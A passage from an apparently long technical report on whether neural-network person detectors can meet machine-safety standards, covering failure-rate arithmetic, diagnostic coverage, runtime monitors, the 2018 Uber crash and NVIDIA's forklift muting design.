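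Ding and colleagues faced a similar gap in the reaction stage, at the other end of the chain. Their robot walks on two legs and would fall over if a contactor cut its power, so this stage depends on the software that keeps the robot balanced. They give no PFH for the stage because nobody has established how the software behaves when something goes wrong.

### Why software has no failure rate

The safety controller in the Siemens chain runs a program, but its failure rate of 2 per billion hours does not include programming errors. Programming errors are systematic failures. They do not result from ageing, so there is no basis for estimating their rate.

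The required level determines how carefully people have to develop the software. ISO 13849-1 uses a simplified V model, named after the shape of its diagram. Developers first specify what the software must do, and someone who did not write the specification should review it. They then design the modules and write the code, checking each step against the one before. Going back up the V, they test the modules separately, then together, and finally compare the finished software with the specification. The assessor judges whether they did all this properly but does not produce a number. Hauke and colleagues say that even the best failure figures are worthless if the designers have overlooked something fundamental.

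When a network misses a person while its hardware is working correctly, the miss is not a random hardware failure. It resembles a programming error, because the same image produces the same wrong output every time. But the V model of software development starts from a written specification, and a person detector has only its training data.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found the same difficulty in the functional safety standard for cars. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and it assumes that developers can specify each component completely. A trained model does not fit, because it has some error rate even when training goes as planned. Salay and colleagues still saw some use for the standard in machine learning, arguing that a wrong output for some input is a familiar kind of software failure and that developers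 can write partial specifications, such as a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall. That rule would remove some false alarms but would not find anyone the model had missed.

Such an error is called a performance insufficiency. The system has no fault and runs as designed, but it gives a wrong result because the design is not good enough for the situation. A separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality, covers these errors. It directs developers to search for situations that expose such weaknesses and to set criteria for how much risk may remain. It has no scale of levels comparable to SIL or PL.

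### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

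The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour. Even with the limit Uber had set on automatic braking, the car could have stopped in roughly 30 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

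The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. It then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car hit her at about 63 kilometres per hour.

A PFH calculation for the sensors, computers and brakes would have given the same result before the crash, after it, and after Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, Uber removed the problem by changing the design, without replacing any parts, though it was describing a situation it already knew about.

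The sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software made errors in classifying her and predicting her path, so the crash is not a pure case of a detector missing somebody. Uber relied on a human operator as well as the software to prevent collisions. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

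### Treating misses as systematic failures

One way to fit misses into the existing system is to classify them with programming errors. The definition supports this, since a miss recurs under the same conditions and only a design change, in this case retraining, will help. Developers would control misses through their process, by specifying which people and postures the training data must cover, checking the labels, testing the result and documenting everything. PFH would still cover only the hardware.

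Such a process is worth having, since a requirement that the data include people carrying boxes might have prevented some of the Fraunhofer detector's errors. But the standards leave software out of the failure rate on the assumption that a good process makes the remaining errors negligible. Developers of a neural network know when they release it that errors remain, and their tests give some idea of how many. Salay and colleagues thought that more or better training data alone was unlikely ever to make the error rate low enough for the higher integrity levels in cars. Retraining a network to remove one error may also introduce others, because a new training run can produce a different model even when the data is unchanged.

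Classifying misses this way also hides differences between detectors. Two companies that follow the same approved process could receive the same level even if one company's detector misses one visitor in 100 and the other's misses one in 10,000.

### Charging misses to the failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland propose that the designer set aside part of the budget for random dangerous failures to cover a trained model's errors. They argue that many trained models are statistical models, comparable to a straight line fitted to a set of points, so their decisions have some probability of being wrong. The designer would still need a controlled development process, and the usual assessment would still apply.

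The errors can be called random, even though the same image always gives the same output, because nobody knows who will walk in next, in what posture or in what light.

Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. The values in each group follow a bell curve, and the system calls everything above a threshold z "right". If it is dangerous to call a left object "right", the probability of a dangerous error is

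α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m is the mean of the left group, σ its standard deviation, and Φ the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The designer knows m and σ only from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe replace them with pessimistic estimates. They then add 2γ, where γ is the probability that a true value is even worse than its estimate. They allow a SIL 1 function to fail on one demand in ten and give half of this to the hardware. The other half, 0.05, goes to the AI, with 0.025 for α and 0.025 for 2γ.

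The result depends on the bell curve being the right model, and they say nobody can take that for granted in practice. They call the example academic. As far as they knew in 2020, nobody had published a complete safety argument for any application of AI.

### One miss in a thousand entries

Suppose the detector in the example cell misses one person in every 1,000 entries. At 20 entries an hour, that is 0.02 misses an hour, or one every 50 hours. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the detector's miss rate is 20,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, it would have to miss fewer than 5 people in 100 million entries, and a single cell would take about 570 years to reach 100 million entries. Even PL b would allow fewer than 5 misses in 10 million entries. The rest of the chain makes no practical difference, because equipment like that in the Siemens example contributes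 less than 1% of the failure rate that PL d allows.

This conversion is an illustration and does not appear in ISO 13849-1. Treating a miss as equal to a hardware failure is debatable, because a relay that has welded shut stays that way, while a detector that has missed one person will usually detect the next. Suppose a relay fails once in a million hours and nobody discovers it until the end of an eight-hour shift, by which time 160 people have entered without protection. That averages 0.00016 unprotected entries an hour. The detector, at 0.02 an hour, still causes 125 times as many. The designer cannot shrink the gap by arguing that most people would step out of the arm's way, because the risk assessment has already used that argument to arrive at PL d instead of PL e.

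The choice of scale can also mislead. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, IEC 61508 sets the SIL by the probability of failure per demand, the scale Braband and Schäbe use. SIL 2 then covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100, so a detector that misses one person in 1,000 would qualify on this criterion. If one person a year walked in, the detector would also qualify on the hourly scale, since one miss in 1,000 years is about 1.1 in 10 million hours, within the band for PL d and SIL 2. With 20 people an hour, the same detector's rate of misses is 20,000 times the limit. The failure rate of a processor hardly changes with the number of visitors, but the hourly rate of misses is proportional to it, so a manufacturer could not give a PFH for misses on a detector's data sheet without saying how many people are expected to walk in.

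The bell curve in Braband and Schäbe's example illustrates how hard such a low rate would be to justify. An error probability of 0.025 puts the threshold about two standard deviations from the mean, where a few hundred measurements are enough to check fairly well whether the curve fits. For 5 errors in 100 million, the threshold has to be about 5.3 standard deviations away. Hardly anyone would have measurements that far out, so the claimed rate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

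An average miss rate can also hide who bears the risk. A welded relay endangers whoever enters next, but a detector may miss some people more often than others. Suppose one entry in 200 is by somebody carrying a large box, and the detector misses a fifth of those people and nobody else. The average is still one miss in 1,000 entries, but if the same worker always carries the boxes, the detector misses that worker on about a fifth of trips and never misses colleagues with empty hands.

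## What diagnostic coverage covers in a neural network

Relays and processors also fail more often than a performance level allows, and designers make up for this with automatic checks. If a check finds a broken part and keeps the machine stopped, the failure no longer endangers anyone. By the same reasoning, a check that found 99% of a detector's misses would cut undetected misses in the example cell from 0.02 an hour to 0.0002. The high diagnostic coverage that makers of AI computers advertise applies to hardware failures. Researchers are developing a different kind of check for misses, the runtime monitor, but its results so far are much weaker.

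### How a check earns its percentage

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is a ratio of two rates:

DC = λDD / λD

λD is the rate of all dangerous failures of a part, and λDD is the rate of those that automatic checks detect. ISO 13849-1 sorts the result into four bands. Below 60% counts as no coverage, 60% to just under 90% is low, 90% to just under 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high. Category 4, the most demanding structure, requires high coverage.

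A contactor fails dangerously when its contacts weld shut. To detect this, manufacturers add a small auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones so that it cannot close while any of them is welded. The controller checks the auxiliary contact after every switch-off and prevents the machine from restarting if it has not closed. Until the weld is detected, a second contactor in series cuts the power. ISO 13849-1 assigns this kind of direct monitoring a diagnostic coverage of 99%. A contactor that fails dangerously once in 100 years then has an undetected dangerous failure once in 10,000 years.

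The Siemens emergency stop described by Ding and colleagues reaches at least 99% diagnostic coverage in this way at its reaction end. At its detection end, it reaches the same level by comparing two signals from the button. If one contact opens and the other does not, the input module reports a fault. A light curtain can test itself by switching its emitters on one after another. A receiver that still signals light while its emitter is off must be faulty, and the device detects the fault before anyone reaches through.

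ISO 13849-1 calculates the coverage of a whole channel by averaging the coverage of its parts, giving more weight to parts that fail more often. The earlier channel has a sensor (150 years), a logic unit (300 years) and a contactor (100 years). If coverage is 99% for the sensor, 90% for the logic unit and zero for the contactor, the average is (0.99/150 + 0.90/300 + 0/100) ÷ (1/150 + 1/300 + 1/100), or 48%. Monitoring the contactor with 99% coverage raises the average to 97.5%.

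These figures depend on engineers being able to list the ways a contactor fails and estimate how often each occurs, which gives them λD. They also depend on the failure lasting long enough to be detected. A welded contact stays welded, so a test can find it before the next demand. In category 2, where a single channel relies on periodic tests, ISO 13849-1 generally calls for at least 100 tests per demand. With 20 people entering the example cell each hour, the channel would need a test at least every 1.8 seconds.

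### Checks on the computer that runs the network

NVIDIA, whose chips run many neural networks, sells an industrial computer called IGX Thor with built-in safety hardware. In July, *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) reported the launch of the company's robot safety platform, which is based on IGX Thor. The figures that follow come from NVIDIA.

The computer's main memory has error correction. It stores extra bits with each block of data, and a circuit recalculates them when the processor reads the block. Typical codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA also lists monitors for temperature, clock and voltage, and a self-test of the whole chip to find latent faults, which have no effect yet but could later disable a check.

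A separate part of the chip, the Functional Safety Island, has redundant processors with their own memory, power supply and clocks. It monitors the main processors and collects their error signals. An independent microcontroller on the circuit board adds another layer of monitoring. Designers can also pair different computing units, such as the graphics processor and the main processor, so that one can check the other.

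The layers exchange heartbeats, which are regular signals that a program is still running, and a watchdog raises an alarm when the signal stops. ISO 13849-1 credits a simple watchdog with only 60% diagnostic coverage, because a processor can keep to its schedule while producing wrong results. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), a study of radiation effects on hardware that runs neural networks, reports that a watchdog "can detect a stopped workload but cannot verify a completed inference" (one run of the network). It recommends counting stopped workloads and wrong inferences separately, since they need different monitors and different recoveries.

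NVIDIA supports its claim of high diagnostic coverage by citing more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip. The number of mechanisms does not determine the coverage, because one may protect most of the memory and another a single register. The more informative product brief rates the chip's protection against random hardware failures at ASIL B, the second of four levels in the car standard ISO 26262, and describes it as "compatible up to" SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island. For ASIL B, the ISO 26262 target is for 90% of the relevant failure rate to be either harmless or controlled by a safety mechanism. James describes the island as certified to SIL 3 capability, whereas NVIDIA writes "SIL 3 capable". An assessor would need the detailed failure analysis, which NVIDIA offers to customers. NVIDIA releases its application note on safety only under a non-disclosure agreement.

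### What happens when a bit flips

Researchers study how hardware faults affect a network by injecting faults, usually bit flips, and comparing the output with that of an undisturbed run. The effect depends greatly on which bit is flipped. If a network stores the value 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about a ten-millionth. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate the calculations in later layers. One such flip can erase most of the objects from the output for an image, and a permanently stuck bit can do so in image after image. *Global Clipper* (2024) presents a way to protect object detectors by clipping values outside the normal range.

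In *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, Brown (2026) injected random faults into the memory that configures the programmable circuits of a chip running YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Depending on the configuration and the size of the network, up to 9% of the faults either made the system hang or silently changed its output. In a circuit designed by hand, 2.55% of the faults had an effect. Building that circuit in triplicate and taking a majority vote reduced the share to between 0.5% and 0.6%, but required roughly three times the circuitry. Brown was working on satellites and used overhead pictures of aircraft, so the experiment does not show how often such faults would make a detector miss a person.

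In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware faults in a lane-keeping network and traced their effects on the car's path, on three types of road and in three conditions of light and weather. Faults did the most damage in the layers that extract features from the image and in some of the output layers. How far the car strayed also depended considerably on the road and traffic, so the danger of a given fault cannot be judged from the network alone. The same would apply to a robot cell, where losing a detection matters only if somebody is near the arm.

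Protection can take less computation than triplication. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor* (2018) reports that duplicating selected YOLO layers detected more than 90% of errors for less than 60% extra computation. If a network in the example cell took 0.1 seconds per image, 60% more computation would delay the stop by 0.06 seconds. In that time the person would walk about 10 centimetres and the arm would move about 6, so the protective separation distance would grow by about 16 centimetres.

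Such percentages depend on which faults the experimenters choose. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) compares two checks on the matrix multiplications of an NVIDIA graphics processor. The first check detected every single-bit fault and 95% of faults from a deliberately difficult class, in which the errors happened to be spread over several rows of the matrix. When the experimenters confined the errors to one row, the same check detected none in ten trials. The second check detected all 60 faults in its main test.

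Fault-injection tests often use single-bit flips because they are easy to inject. But *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), based on more than three million hours of simulator time, found that faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor mostly corrupt several bits at once. A check that detects 100% of injected single-bit flips may therefore detect a smaller share of the faults that occur in service.

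Nobody can test every combination of bit flips. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) cites over 53 billion possible double-bit flips for one production driver-assistance system. Random injection rarely hits the hazardous ones, so the paper's method first selects the weights that most influence the car's path and then searches their bits. This is a good way to find dangerous faults, but the share of tested faults that prove dangerous cannot serve as a failure rate, because real faults are no more likely to hit influential weights than others.

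"Fault injection" sometimes also refers to degrading camera images. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) uses the term this way, with over 350,000 examples of blur, fog, darkness and camera failure. These tests measure how well a network performs on degraded images and have no bearing on the computer's diagnostic coverage.

### A healthy chip that misses someone

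Hardware fault injection uses the network's fault-free output as the correct reference. If the network fails to detect a person bending over a box even without a fault, a run with an injected fault that misses the same person still passes the test.

The checks on the chip work on the same principle. When the network in the example cell misses a visitor, error correction finds the weights unchanged since training. Two processors running the same calculation produce the same result, that the cell is empty. The self-test passes and the heartbeat arrives on time. If the computer has one dangerous hardware failure per million hours, raising its diagnostic coverage from 90% to 99% reduces the undetected failures from 0.1 to 0.01 over that period, but the network still misses 20,000 people.

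### Monitors that examine the image

A runtime monitor separately checks during operation whether the detector's input or output is reliable. The simplest monitors check the camera image. NVIDIA's Safety AI Monitor raises an alert if a camera is blocked, a connection drops or the image looks abnormal. It also checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the data that developers used to train and test the model. After an alert, the robot falls back on its own protective sensors. NVIDIA mentions dimmed lighting and steam in front of a camera as typical triggers, but gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

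*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured both for three monitors of a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The network made an error in about 20% of 2,212 test images, by missing the runway, locating it too imprecisely or reporting one in the wrong place.

One monitor checks operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. Another measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, pixel variation and number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The third compares values inside the network with those that accompanied correct detections during training. The table converts the published results into shares of errors and of images.

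| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Inside the network | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors, so the monitors of operating conditions and image properties did hardly better than chance. The monitor inside the network did about twice as well as chance. Together, the monitors missed half of the errors while rejecting two in five images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

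The image monitor was far more useful on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. It rejected every image with medium or strong defocus blur, so it caught every error in them. But with medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only about one error in six.

In a factory, a check like this is suited to detecting a dirty lens or a failed lamp. These conditions last, affect everyone who enters the cell, and can be found while it is empty, so they resemble the hardware faults for which diagnostic coverage was invented. But a sharp, well-lit image of a person bending over a box has ordinary brightness and plenty of edges, so the monitor would accept it even if the network failed to detect the person.

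### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs and likely misses

More elaborate out-of-distribution detectors compare the values inside the network with those from training images, on the assumption that a network makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well three standard methods recognise images in which a YOLO detector has missed a person. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen image with a miss as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one, so 50% is chance. The three methods scored between 52% and 54% on everyday photographs. The detector evidently missed people in familiar scenes, and measuring unfamiliarity did little to identify those images.

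Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the detector's misses. Its inputs are the detector's internal values and a description of the same image by DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. The monitor turns each input into a list of 64 numbers and learns to make the two lists similar when the detector has found everyone in the image. At run time, it rejects the image if the two lists differ too much. Two unrelated lists of that length almost never match, so the monitor tends to raise an alarm on meaningless input.

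This monitor reached an AUROC of 93%. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. When the monitor's threshold was set for a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. In good conditions, the miss rate therefore fell by 57%, from 35.7% to 15.5%, but in rain, snow or fog it fell by only 16%.

The example cell could not operate with such a monitor. At 36,000 frames an hour, a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 rejected frames per camera, or one every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce stops but delay the response to a real miss. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running the monitor only on every few frames to save computation, but a person could then walk some way before the next check.

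### Monitors that follow the scene over time

A monitor can compare the detector's successive outputs and stop the robot arm if a person disappears without having reached an exit, since people can't vanish from the middle of a factory floor. This catches a person whom the detector finds at the edge of the cell and then loses next to the arm. If the detector never found the person, perhaps because they came in carrying a box, the monitor has no earlier detection to compare and can't catch the error.

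*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a neural network that detects road users in laser scans. The monitor uses the network's internal values instead of its output. It summarises these values for each scan and checks for changes over about 1.5 seconds that suggest a miss. It then estimates the probability that the network has missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car. The network missed at least one in that area in 15% of the 6,019 test scans.

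Following the scene over time helped a little. The AUROC rose from 69% for single scans to 70% for sequences. The threshold can be set to catch almost any share of the scans with a miss, but the false alarms grow with it:

| Scans with a miss that the monitor flags | Scans without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying scans with a missed object, with an AUROC of 44%. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that these scans tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them gets a high score. A person the detector misses may have no score at all. The researchers present their monitor as a supplementary signal that needs little computation, and do not claim that it could ensure safety by itself.

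### Known test targets

A designer can also place an object that the detector should always report, such as a mannequin in a corner of the cell, in the camera's view and have the arm stop whenever the detector misses it. NVIDIA offers related services called watermarking and camera testing but publishes no detection rate for them. In watermarking, the sender typically adds a known pattern or counter to each image so that the receiver can detect a frozen or corrupted picture.

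A test target is the closest equivalent to a light curtain's self-test, because it checks the whole chain from the lens to the output many times a second. It would reveal a dead camera, a frozen image or a network with damaged weights. But a detector that recognises an upright mannequin in the corner may still miss a crouching worker in the middle of the cell. This kind of miss happens only while the person is in view, so repeated successful tests in an empty cell cannot rule it out.

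### Whether a detection rate can count as diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a check detects. For a contactor, the designer divides the rate of detected dangerous failures by the rate of all dangerous failures, which comes from experience with many similar parts. Suppose a supplier reports that its monitor catches 99% of a detector's misses and enters this as high diagnostic coverage. To calculate coverage for a particular cell, the supplier would need the rate of all misses there, including those that neither the monitor nor anyone else noticed. The studies use images in which people have already marked every object, so they measure the share of errors the monitor catches in that collection only.

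The mix of images then determines the result. A monitor might catch every miss caused by darkness or a dirty lens but only a tenth of those caused by unusual postures. If darkness and dirty lenses cause 90% of the misses in the test and unusual postures cause the rest, the monitor catches 91%, which would be medium coverage under ISO 13849-1. In a well-lit hall where darkness and dirty lenses cause only 5% of the misses, the same monitor catches 14.5%, which would be rated "none".

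Hardware coverage is not exact either. Designers often take it from a table in the standard, and it can depend heavily on the chosen faults, as with the check that dropped from 95% to zero when the errors fell in one row. That is a reason not to treat 99% as a precise measurement. But engineers can use gate-level simulation, particle beams and returned parts to learn which hardware faults really occur. To learn which misses occur in a cell, somebody would have to record people entering it over a long period, label what the detector overlooked, and repeat the exercise when the work or the workers changed.

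A check must also keep working when the thing it checks has failed, which is why NVIDIA gives its safety island a separate power supply and clock. A monitor that reads the detector's internal values lacks this independence. Under the strongest image noise that Dario and colleagues tried, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor inside it caught only 6% of those errors while rejecting 13% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more errors. The DINO-based monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues uses a second network, yet most of its benefit disappeared in bad weather, when a detector is likely to need it.

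Diagnostic coverage also has no term for false alarms. This hardly matters for a contactor, because a working auxiliary contact rarely indicates a weld when there is none. But a monitor that rejected every image would have a coverage of 100% while preventing the robot from moving at all. The percentage of misses that a monitor detects therefore means little unless the supplier also states the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

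The supplier's 99% would not be enough for the example cell, even if an assessor accepted it in full. It would leave 0.0002 of the 0.02 misses an hour, or one every 5,000 hours, which is 200 times the limit for PL d. To get below the limit, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.995% of the misses. Even when set to catch 99%, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested on road traffic raised a false alarm on more than nine out of ten scans without a miss.

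## Where the learned part sits: adding a stop, replacing a sensor or switching one off

The detector in the example cell misses one visitor in 1,000, and no runtime monitor described so far would bring that within the limit for PL d. A designer can still decide what happens after a miss. With the same network, a miss may interrupt production for half a minute in one factory and kill a worker in another, depending on which other devices can stop the machine and whether the network can override them.

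### One miss in four designs

Suppose a worker carries a large box into the example cell and bends down within the arm's reach to put it on the floor, and the network doesn't detect the worker for two seconds.

In the most cautious design, the cell also has a safety laser scanner, which stops the arm whenever anything solid comes closer than the protective separation distance. The network only helps production. When it detects somebody approaching, the control system slows the arm or sends it to work on the far side, so the scanner seldom has to stop it. If the network misses the worker, the arm continues at full speed until the scanner stops it, and the factory loses the time it takes to restart. The scanner protects the worker in that case only if its zone is large enough for an arm at full speed. With the earlier figures, the zone must extend 1.21 metres, against 0.81 metres at half speed.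 A designer who chooses 0.81 metres because the network will already have slowed the arm has made the worker's safety depend on the network again.

A network can also add stops. The arm then runs only while both the scanner and the network report the cell clear, so either can stop it. This helps where the scanner has gaps, since many scanners sweep a single horizontal plane at leg height and do not detect a hand that reaches in above it. If the network misses the worker with the box, the scanner still detects the legs. If it misses a hand above the plane, the arm keeps moving, as it would have without the network. A miss therefore leaves the cell no more dangerous than before, as long as nobody removes a guard or shortens a safety distance because the network was added.

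In the cell described so far, the network is the only detector. The arm does not stop for the worker with the box, who has to notice the arm and get out of the way. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* includes a sample application that also relies on the network alone, unless the robot has its own sensors. External cameras measure the distance between a person and a humanoid robot. The robot works normally above 2 metres, slows down between 1 and 2 metres, and makes an emergency stop below 1 metre. If the network never detects the person, the system measures no distance and sends no stop command.

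Muting means temporarily switching off a protective device under defined conditions. Factories have long muted light curtains to let pallets through. The curtain is muted only if sensors on the conveyor respond in an order and at intervals that fit a pallet but not a person, and it becomes active again once the pallet has passed. A neural network's output can also serve as the condition for muting. Suppose the control system mutes the scanner in the example cell whenever the network reports a cart and no person, and the worker with the box walks in beside a cart. The scanner detects the worker, but the network detects only the cart, so the control system ignores the scanner and the arm keeps moving.

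When the network is the only detector, 0.02 entries an hour are unprotected. If muting applied to a quarter of all entries, the rate would be 0.005 an hour, which is still 5,000 times the limit for PL d. A working scanner would have prevented all of these unprotected entries.

### How cameras switch off a forklift's protection

NVIDIA has worked out a muting design in detail for automated trailer loading, in which a driverless forklift carries pallets into a lorry trailer. According to NVIDIA, the forklift's onboard sensors register the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. Muting its protection would let it work at normal speed, but only if something else makes sure that nobody is there. In NVIDIA's design, cameras mounted around the loading bay do this. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the arrangement a "virtual fence" and describes it as a safety concept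 inspected by TÜV Rheinland, which is not the same as a certified installation.

A neural network detects and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. Other software compares their tracks with two shapes that the installer has drawn, a tripwire across the entrance of the trailer and a restricted region around the loading area. Each crossing or entry produces a message. Another program combines the messages from different cameras, discards any that arrive late, and passes the rest to the decision maker, which can run on the chip's separate safety island.

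In NVIDIA's reference software, the decision maker tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer, and whether anyone is in the restricted region. It adds one to the count when a person crosses the tripwire inwards and subtracts one when a person crosses it outwards. It sends the command to mute the forklift's own sensors only when the forklift is inside, the count is zero and the region is clear; otherwise it sends the command to restore protection. A worker who steps into the region therefore switches the sensors back on, provided the network detects the step.

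The decision maker also repeatedly sends a command to restore the forklift's protection if messages stop arriving, go out of date or skip a number in the sequence. It returns to normal operation only when an external controller sends a release request and every fault has cleared.

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a runtime monitor that checks the cameras. The monitor first learns the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour of each camera's picture, then reports the camera as untrustworthy if the picture departs from this for long enough. At start-up it treats every camera as untrustworthy until it has received a run of good images. It does not check whether the network has detected everyone.

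The concept and the current reference software differ on what an alarm does. In NVIDIA's description of the concept, an alarm makes the decision maker reactivate the forklift's own protection. The software latches protection on when all the cameras have failed, but if only one is untrustworthy, the decision maker discards that camera's messages, which could include a report that a worker has just walked in.

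NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes another gap in the version that merges several cameras into one three-dimensional view: messages from the merged view still count as trusted when one of those cameras becomes untrustworthy. The guide also describes a sample program that stands in for the forklift and checks for a regular signal from the decision maker. By default, the program raises a fault only after nearly a minute without that signal. A person could walk the length of a trailer several times in that period, so a real forklift would need a far shorter deadline for ending a mute automatically.

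NVIDIA's *Release Notes* call this software an early access release and warn against using some of its features in production. One of these, a second monitor that checks the perception software, can cause the decision maker to ignore messages without ordering a safe state. Customers write their own decision logic, so a finished system need not have any of these weaknesses. But in a muting design, ignoring doubtful information is not automatically safe, because a message ignored while protection is off may be the one that would have restored it. While protection is on, ignoring a message causes some delay.

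### The hazard that now rests on the network

While its protection is muted, the forklift can strike a person in the trailer or at its entrance, or crush them against the cargo. Preventing this depends on the network detecting the person, because the forklift's own sensors, which might have detected them, are off. Elsewhere in the warehouse those sensors are on, so the forklift keeps its usual protection even if the cameras miss someone.

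Because of the way the software counts people, a brief miss can cause a lasting error. In the example cell, the network gets a new chance to detect a person in every image, but at the trailer it has to detect them as they cross the tripwire. If it fails, the count stays at zero for as long as they remain inside. The network has more images in which to detect them while they walk through the restricted region on the way in, but the region counts as clear again once they leave it. A similar error occurs when two people walk in close together and register as one. When one of them leaves, the count returns to zero, and the forklift may drive in while the other is still inside and unprotected. The earlier comparison with a welded relay favoured the detector because its misses are usually short, and this design loses part of that advantage.

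Releasing a latched fault also resets the stored information, including the count. Somebody therefore has to look into the trailer before allowing the release.

A light curtain at the entrance could restore protection while the forklift is inside, so that the network would no longer be the only means of detecting a late arrival. Nothing else should cross the entrance during that time, so the curtain would not have to distinguish a person from a pallet. The forklift would have to mute the curtain each time it drove through, as in conventional muting, and somebody would have to confirm at the start that the trailer was empty.

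### A back-up, a supervisor or several networks

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, describes three patterns for building a safe system around a learned component. Egawa and Mariani summarise them from the November 2022 draft.

One option is a back-up that uses no AI. It does the job less well but safely, and takes over when a check finds that conditions are no longer safe for using the network. The back-up may simply be a stop. In the trailer concept, it is the forklift's own sensors, which stay off if the network misses a worker and the monitor raises no alarm.

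Another is a supervisor, a simpler program that keeps the network's output within a range known to be safe. The designer sets this range in advance or has the program calculate it during operation. A supervisor suits a network that plans movements, because an ordinary program can compare a commanded speed or position with a limit regardless of how the network produced the command.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes such a system, the AI Safety Envelope, developed for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in various ways. Its motion planner had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which guarantees nothing about the planner's output. The team listed the ways the AI could go wrong and surrounded the planner with measures that protect, monitor and check it. In 10,000 simulated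 scenarios, every measure increased the share that ended safely, and the full envelope did better than any single measure, which suggests that the measures dealt with different problems. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely alone, so the arm finished fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages for safety or for completed tasks.

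An envelope can keep an arm away from a worker only if it has the worker's position. If a learned detector supplies that position and misses the worker, the envelope cannot account for them. A supervisor cannot do much by limiting the detector's output either, because a false report that the cell is empty is the same output the detector correctly gives for most of the day. A supervisor could cap the arm's speed even when the detector reports an empty cell. That would make a miss less harmful, but it would also give up much of the productivity the detector was meant to provide.

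Egawa and Mariani reserve the remaining pattern, redundancy, for cases where no back-up or safe range is available. Several networks do the same job, and a voter combines their results. The networks should differ so that they do not all make the same mistakes. The draft suggests varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data, ways of framing the problem, computer hardware, sensors and types of AI.

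### Two networks and the same missed person

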